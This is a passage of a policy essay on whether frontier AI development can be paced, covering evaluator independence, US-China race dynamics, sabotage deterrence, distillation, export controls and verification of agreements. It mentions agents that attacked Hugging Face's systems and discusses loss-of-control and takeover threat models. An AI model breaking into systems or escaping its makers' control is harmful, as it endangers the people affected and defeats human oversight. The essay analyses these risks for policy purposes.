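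Rivals and the public will believe the reports only if the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative notes that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its recent assessment, so the Accenture contract seems the greater concern, because an evaluator with that much to lose has a reason to avoid offending its client. Government funding, or a levy on all developers, would weaken this incentive.

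Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Askell and colleagues compare two American industry self-regulation schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose penalties. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ignore their findings or end their access.

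### Can restraint last?

The events of 2026 disprove the simplest form of the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI kept a model from customers while Google was releasing new ones. Anthropic acted before the summer's incidents, so not every act of restraint followed an accident.

However, the pauses lasted between two weeks and about four months, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They also did little to slow the field. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, even though the company had paused some of its training that summer. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks of progress a year and still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as it used to.

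Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Voluntary action hasn't produced that, and longer pauses would probably be harder because the conditions for cooperation weaken over time. A company risks losing more ground to rivals with each month it waits, while alarm over the last incident fades. Anthropic says it will delay pretraining again if its safety work isn't good enough by January. If it does while its rivals keep releasing better models, that will be stronger evidence for voluntary restraint than anything that happened in 2026.

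## What drives the contest between the United States and China?

American companies made each of the 2026 pauses voluntarily. A government that fears a foreign rival may not want its companies to pause, and may block a law requiring them to. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and each government worries about what the other would do with better AI. Political scientists have long studied how such worries can push two states into an arms race even when neither plans to attack.

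### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explained why some of these situations are much more dangerous than others. He asked whether attack is easier than defence, and whether states can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The answers give four combinations:

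| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm just as aggressors do, and striking first pays | States alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe at once |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is tempting, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

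Jervis added that a rival's good intentions are little comfort, because leaders change their minds or lose office.

Several uses of AI fall in or near the most dangerous box. A model that finds software flaws can be used to repair one's own computers or break into someone else's. A program that recognises objects in satellite images can be used to watch a border for tanks or to find the mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early. Using AI to speed up military decisions can be threatening too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations.

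AI that designs drugs or runs factories is less alarming than military AI, but a general-purpose model can do both peaceful and military work on the same chips. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the computers inside are doing. Even caution can look hostile from abroad. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep it away from hackers. An official in Beijing could reasonably have seen this as an American company keeping a powerful hacking tool for itself and its partners.

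It is less clear that AI makes attack easier overall. A country that gets a better model first can repair flaws in its own systems before anyone exploits them. But it can also attack its rival's systems until the rival has repaired them too. Both countries therefore want to be ahead, even if each cares only about defence.

### The missile gap

A wrong estimate of a rival's strength can speed up an arms race, as it did in the late 1950s. Soviet boasts led the United States to build missiles quickly against a Soviet force that hardly existed, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs helped correct the estimate in 1961, but the programme continued, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

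In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that the United States wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then, the American overestimate of Soviet strength in 1957 had helped to cause a rapid Soviet buildup, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Governments can misjudge AI in the same way, and would find the error harder to correct. Analysts could count missile silos in photographs, but they cannot use photographs to determine how capable an unreleased model is.

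### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. If the leading country reached that point a year before its rival, it could make ten years' worth of progress before the rival got there, so a one-year lead would become a much larger gap in what their systems can do.

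Aschenbrenner thought such a lead would be decisive in war. He compared it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won quickly and with few losses. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, since robot soldiers and police would not refuse orders. On this view, the free world has to win by a large enough margin to leave time for safety work.

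Dario Amodei made a similar argument in early 2025, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. He said that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing because AI's economic and military value was so great. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He saw less hope of cooperation between countries than between American companies, since one law can bind all the companies but no authority governs both countries.

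The White House described the prize differently in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), writing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is mainly a contest for customers, infrastructure and influence, in which coming second would be disappointing but survivable. The plan also called for research into how models work and for tests of frontier systems for national-security risks, so speed was not the only goal of official policy.

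President Trump's statement in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. That month he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Would the first country win for good?

The claim of a lasting advantage depends on how much AI speeds up research. With the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic in November, a one-year lag would equal two years of progress at the old pace, not ten. Advances in software also take time to become military power, because a country still has to build and test the weapons and train people to use them. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but didn't turn its monopoly into lasting control of the Soviet Union.

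None of this rules out a much faster acceleration later. But anyone who wants a country to accept a large risk for a decisive lead has to show that the lead would be decisive and that the follower couldn't soon copy the leader's advances.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the decisive advantage for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A congressional commission had just recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop AI as capable as humans. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions which make such a race attractive also make it self-defeating:

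- If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished.
- If it is powerful enough to defeat a great power, it is powerful enough to do terrible harm when its makers lose control, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
- If it gives a government overwhelming power abroad, it also gives whoever controls it overwhelming power at home, which threatens the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

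The race therefore becomes more dangerous as the advantage from winning it grows. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reject the part of this argument that depends on it, but still has to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would do nothing while it was being overtaken.

The argument supports avoiding a race more strongly than it supports one country stopping alone. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the assurance game described earlier, so a country that expects its rival to continue may still prefer to race. If China were going to build an uncontrollable system whatever the United States did, American restraint wouldn't remove the danger. Both countries could remove it by holding back together, if each could check on the other.

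### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. Talk of a race makes it harder to discuss risks openly, because anyone who urges caution seems to be helping the enemy. It can also start a race, because when American officials say they must win, Chinese officials have to consider what the United States intends to do to China if it wins.

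In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was in the race. He found little evidence that its government was pursuing superintelligence as a route to dominance, and argued that its policies were mostly about using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, the United States may be misjudging China's aims as it misjudged the Soviet missile arsenal during the "missile gap".

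His argument is about the government, but some Chinese companies clearly have larger ambitions. DeepSeek says it aims for artificial general intelligence, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly described superintelligence as a goal. A government that first wanted useful products could also change its mind after seeing American officials treat superintelligence as a weapon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the autumn of 2026 that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Chinese government's race to superintelligence, which was a fiction in 2025, could therefore become real, partly because people believed in it.

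### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued instead that the danger of a pre-emptive attack could keep the peace. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every state would know this, none would gain by seeking dominance. This arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, is attractive largely because it does not depend on trust.

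The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A state considering sabotage would have to act on signs of progress inside a rival's laboratory, where the decisive step might be a new training method that needs no extra buildings. Waiting for certainty may take too long, so the state might act on weak signs and attack an ordinary research project.

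Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a dash for dominance in any given year. Suppose also that spies would detect 90 per cent of real dashes but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise on average 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three quarters of the alarms would be wrong. A state that responded to every alarm with sabotage would mostly be attacking rivals that had done nothing unusual.

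Defence against sabotage recreates the security dilemma. A country that moves its computers underground may only want to protect them from spies and criminals, but the move also removes its rival's means of stopping it. The rival then has a reason to strike before the move is complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce such dangers by agreeing on rules and making projects easier to observe. With good enough inspection, though, the two countries might agree on limits directly and need the threat of sabotage less.

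### What China's government says and does

China's official plans emphasise deployment. The State Council (China's cabinet) published guidelines on "AI Plus" in August 2025 that set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines cover science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and also call for stronger basic models. A 2017 plan had already set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's government evidently wants to be a leader in AI, but these documents don't present superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win.

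China has regulated AI for longer than the United States has at the federal level. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and submit them to a security assessment. The services must also respect "core socialist values", a requirement that is partly censorship. But the rules exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. Companies can therefore train more capable models internally without triggering them, so the rules do little to slow frontier development. A separate official safety framework, first published in 2024, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance without penalties.

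China's government hasn't endorsed slowing frontier AI development. The harshest response to Amodei's September essay came from the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group. Alberto reports that it complained of technological barriers and a plan to exclude China from global governance. The Foreign Ministry was milder, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

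The complaint about exclusion has a basis in the proposal. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He says these steps needn't happen in strict order, but Chinese officials can still read the plan as rules that others write first and then present to China. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles, as 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against technology barriers and defining national security too broadly, according to El Balad's *الصين*.

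These statements also serve China's interests. A slowdown that left American limits on chip sales in place might preserve the American lead, while a UN process would give China more influence than a group of American allies would. The offer to talk may still be sincere, but it commits China to very little.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have agreed on some things. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the session on 24 September.

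After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a second session and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises a meeting "by November", while the Chinese government says "in November".

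The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate American attack. A quick warning that the break-in was an accident would help, but a state that had attacked on purpose would say the same. To be believed, the sender might have to share technical records that reveal how its systems work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He said each government would also have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

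By mid-November they had said little about these details. They had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

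Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement the next day that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but much vaguer, and it appears in no written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, and the Americans haven't explained how much human involvement is enough. An officer might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

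Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a considerable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, although he gave no details or timetable. He still rejects what he calls "globalist regulation". That position allows a deal between two presidents but not the UN-centred system that China says it wants.

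There is no firm public evidence that the second session of the dialogue took place on 27 November, although *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said that both sides had confirmed that date. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, called for more coordination on AI safety and said that 2027 should be a year of putting agreements into practice, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸*. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has yet publicly proposed a limit on how fast its own companies develop AI.

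## If one country slows down, does its rival take the lead?

The two governments have no agreement, so for now any slowdown would be one country's own choice. American companies are ahead, which gives the United States some room to slow down alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei, who writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead".

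A lead is the time a follower would need to match what the front-runner can do now. Nobody can observe that in advance, so analysts estimate it from how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are today.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller, shrinking gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute judged two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about as good as frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But the institute tested only cyber tasks, and a country can be closer in one skill than in general ability.

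Both of those Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Some estimates compare open models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the gap at 4.4 months and Epoch AI puts it at four. People read these figures as a gap between countries because most of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

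The size of the measured gap also depends on the test, because developers can train a model, perhaps unwittingly, to do well on public questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. An American government centre that used private tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the centre may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap is steady. But McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 level with models about half a year older. That is only about two months less than the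 American government's estimate.

Even with perfect tests, the measured gap between the countries would depend on the method. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. China is then eight months behind if measured from the January model, or four if measured from the May model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through each country's scores and compare those, which would give about six months here.

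All these estimates use public release dates. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

Forecasts that China is about to catch up deserve some skepticism. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but it didn't. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits an American lead of six to eight months in released models.

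### How followers draft

China trails the United States in AI by less than its shortage of chips would suggest. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk attributes the small gap mainly to drafting, a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to face less wind. In AI, a follower benefits from the leader's work through copied outputs, published ideas, cheaper data or theft.

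The most discussed channel is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee as prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a report in which Anthropic says that five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation can work well. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

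Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which sellers often offer to others for far less a few months later. Ideas spread as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

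The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated how much distillation helps China catch up. According to ChinaTalk, the institute first uses the past relationship between computing power and capability to estimate that 16 times the computing power should bring a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying.

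Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so by the institute's figures, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that China recovers by copying therefore equal two doublings, or four times the computing power. This matches 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which says that copying helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

### Limiting computing power or AI-run research

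Suppose the United States made its developers give up half their computing power. On the institute's figures, that would cost 3.25 months, because capability grows with each doubling and the developers would lose only one of their four. What remains of the lead depends on how much China would still gain by copying:

| American computing power compared with China's | Lead without copying | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
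|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible when the lead is small, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks copying can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader.

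The value of doubling computing power is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, which makes a doubling worth between 3.6 and 7.2 months. At the upper end, giving up half the computing power would erase about the whole present lead, unless the rival also recovered less ground by copying.

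A single cut in computing power also shortens a country's lead much less than a limit on growth does. If American computing power stayed fixed while China's doubled every year, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each year, not counting any change in copying. A limit on growth therefore needs an end date or regular review.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or AI-run research would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. A strict limit on AI-run research could use up more. If AI's help raises Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to twice the old rate, as METR estimates, a complete ban would lose nearly ten months of progress, at the old pace, every year. If Chinese developers got as much help from AI and kept using it, the American lead might not last long. A short waiting period before a new model may do research,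 such as Anthropic's 14 days, would slow progress far less.

### Holding finished models back

Waiting longer before release can also delay the follower. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, a Chinese company that copies its outputs might match it by mid-July, 6.5 months later. If the developer waits until July, nobody outside can copy the model before then. A Chinese company working without copying would match it after 13 months, the following February, though copying from July onwards might let it catch up slightly sooner.

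The delay therefore increases the real lead, which is the time between the two countries finishing models of the same quality. Customers wouldn't notice, because the Chinese model would still appear no more than about seven months after the American release. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, but their customers wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

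The 13 months in this example are an upper limit, because followers would still hear about new methods and buy cheaper data during the delay. A company that withheld a model for six months would also have to protect it from theft for that long. A release delay cannot replace pacing, because the company can keep using the model internally.

### What would change the result?

The most obvious risk is that China gets more chips. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. One cause is a shortage of fast memory. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips. China is weaker at producing chips than at designing them. Epoch AI calculates in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a chip from 2022, offered as much computation for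 the money as Nvidia's H100, although Western chips still moved data faster. If Chinese factories solved their problems, the gap in computing power could narrow quickly.

China could also make better use of the chips it has by pooling them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the computing power in a single project is what counts, and that both countries divide theirs among many companies. It estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, and described a scenario in which China put 10 per cent into one national project. If pooling gave China's best project four times its present computing power, China would gain 6.5 months by the institute's figures, which is about the whole lead.

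China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips and memory. She also doubts that talent will shift the balance soon. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

A rival that stole a finished model could skip the work of copying it. If AI progress became self-reinforcing past some threshold, even a brief slowdown would put the leader's position at risk, because a follower that passed the threshold first could gain more in a month than the leader had gained in the previous six. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers may be using the leaders' work to approach that threshold. MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of distillation, already claims that one of its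 models helped with its own training.

Finally, the institute may have overestimated the value of copying. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that distilled data gives a model a useful start but doesn't think it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined how three companies accused by Anthropic had used Claude and found very mixed results. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that large companies have their own data and need copying less than start-ups do, although Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

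If these critics are right, release delays would do less to hold China back. But there would then need to be another explanation for how China stays so close with a sixteenth of the computing power. Computing power may matter less than the institute thinks. If four doublings bring a lead of only 6.5 months, each adds about 1.6 months, so giving up half its computing power would shorten the US lead by less than the table suggests. Or Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, which would make an American slowdown riskier. ChinaTalk finds this second explanation unconvincing, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find efficient methods first.

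Recent events may help show how much copying matters. Anthropic says its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning works poorly for programming, because the model's actions stay visible and the copier can check the code by running it. If the safeguards hold and Chinese models still keep pace in 2027, copying was probably less important than the institute estimated. If Chinese models fall behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because new American limits on chips began to take effect at about the same time.

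### Using export controls to buy time

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and both the United States and the Netherlands block sales to China of the machines that make such chips. In late 2026 the Commerce Department also made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, so losing both would leave it with about 55 per cent of what it has now. On the institute's figures, that would set China back by 2.8 months, almost enough to offset American developers giving up half of their own computing power.

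China probably won't lose all its access to chips, since middlemen may find some to rent in Japan or Kazakhstan and the largest companies have stockpiles. But the president of Tencent has admitted that training of its models will slow down. Controls are only one cause of the shortage. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that limited capital also holds back Chinese developers, particularly start-ups.

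Amodei wants strict export controls alongside pacing and safety talks with China, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Anthropic has argued that export controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

A government that expects to stay two years behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there, and it can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. It also quotes Chan as saying that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

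Export controls also encourage China to replace American chips. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports so that companies will use domestic alternatives. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its models on chips from its own subsidiary. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who says the chip shortage also encourages copying, because distilling Claude is quicker than building everything independently. The controls may therefore give the United States a larger lead for a few years but make China more self-sufficient later.

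That bargain makes sense only if the United States uses the extra time for safety work. Qian doubts it would. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Unless people agree on a target beforehand, any lead can seem too small.

### Could the two countries check an agreement?

If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to fall behind. But each would need to know that the other was complying, and Amodei says this is a serious difficulty for his own plan.

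Chips are the easiest thing to count. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so few factories can produce the best chips, and inspectors could record those chips as they leave. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations to prevent smuggling. Inspectors could use the same information, but they would still miss some chips. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The United States would also need to track Chinese-made chips, using a method both countries trusted.

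Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need so much electricity and cooling. An agreement would have to cover other countries too. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save a short digital fingerprint of the model at intervals during training. The developer would give inspectors a record of each large training run, including its data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the declared runs. They could also repeat short stretches of training to see whether they got the same result.

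This suits one long pretraining run, but developers now train differently. Qian cites an estimate that work after pretraining will use 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, compared with about 5 per cent in early 2024. Much of that work consists of a model attempting tasks repeatedly, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. Inspectors would also struggle to detect small experiments, stolen copies of a model or a new training method that needs half as many chips.

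In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. But they found that many of the necessary tools had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. A year later, employees were still asking governments in their open letter to help develop such tools. An agreement in 2027 would have to rely mostly on chip counts, site visits and informers.

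Imperfect checks might be enough for the United States. If it led by six months and inspectors could find a large secret Chinese training run within two months, it would have time to respond before China overtook it. China has no such margin, because it would fall further behind as soon as the United States cheated, so it has good reason to ask for faster detection or for more chips in return for its agreement. Giving China more chips would reduce the American lead.

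## How much danger would the benefits justify if the odds were known?

Even a slowdown that both countries could verify would make people wait longer for whatever benefits advanced AI can bring. Weighing that delay against the danger is easiest if we pretend to know the odds of disaster. Nobody knows them, and real decisions have to allow for that, but the exercise helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

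### What delay costs

Amodei wants to slow down, but he also describes the harm a delay could do. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. If AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he expects, each year of delay means more people will die of diseases that could have been cured.

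About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 31 million more deaths and a six-week delay to 3.6 million. Politicians would find these deaths easier to accept than a single visible accident because nobody could name the victims.

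Delay would also make people poorer. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes 7 to 8 per cent lower in every later year of the boom. The loss might hardly affect rich people but leave some poor people without medicine or schooling.

These figures assume that benefits arrive as soon as AI makes them possible. But new drugs must still pass clinical trials and be manufactured before hospitals can use them. Under pacing, medical researchers could also keep working with existing models while developers postponed the next generation.

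People would lose far more from a permanent halt than from a short delay. After 40 years without the boom, they would have less than a twentieth of the income they could have had, and they would never get the cures that depended on better AI. An argument against giving up advanced AI for ever therefore doesn't count against waiting a year for it.

### How long should society run the risk?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model of the trade-off. Society uses advanced AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and each year carries a risk δ of human extinction. The chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). If people survive, consumption per person stays at c forever.

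Let u(c) be utility, a number for how good life is at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society should choose T to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. Using AI for a little longer has a cost and a benefit:

- The cost is the extra chance of losing everything, which is δ × u(c) per year.
- The benefit is extra consumption of gc per year, multiplied by u′(c), the utility that one more unit of consumption brings.

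Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives u/(u′c) = g/δ. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value the life of a typical 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption today. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

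If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

With a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, and the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. That value reaches 10 when log c is 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10 per cent growth, compounded continuously, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

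With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, after only four and a half years. Jones's results for three levels of risk aversion are:

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use if the risk is 1% a year | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction | If the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Stop at once |
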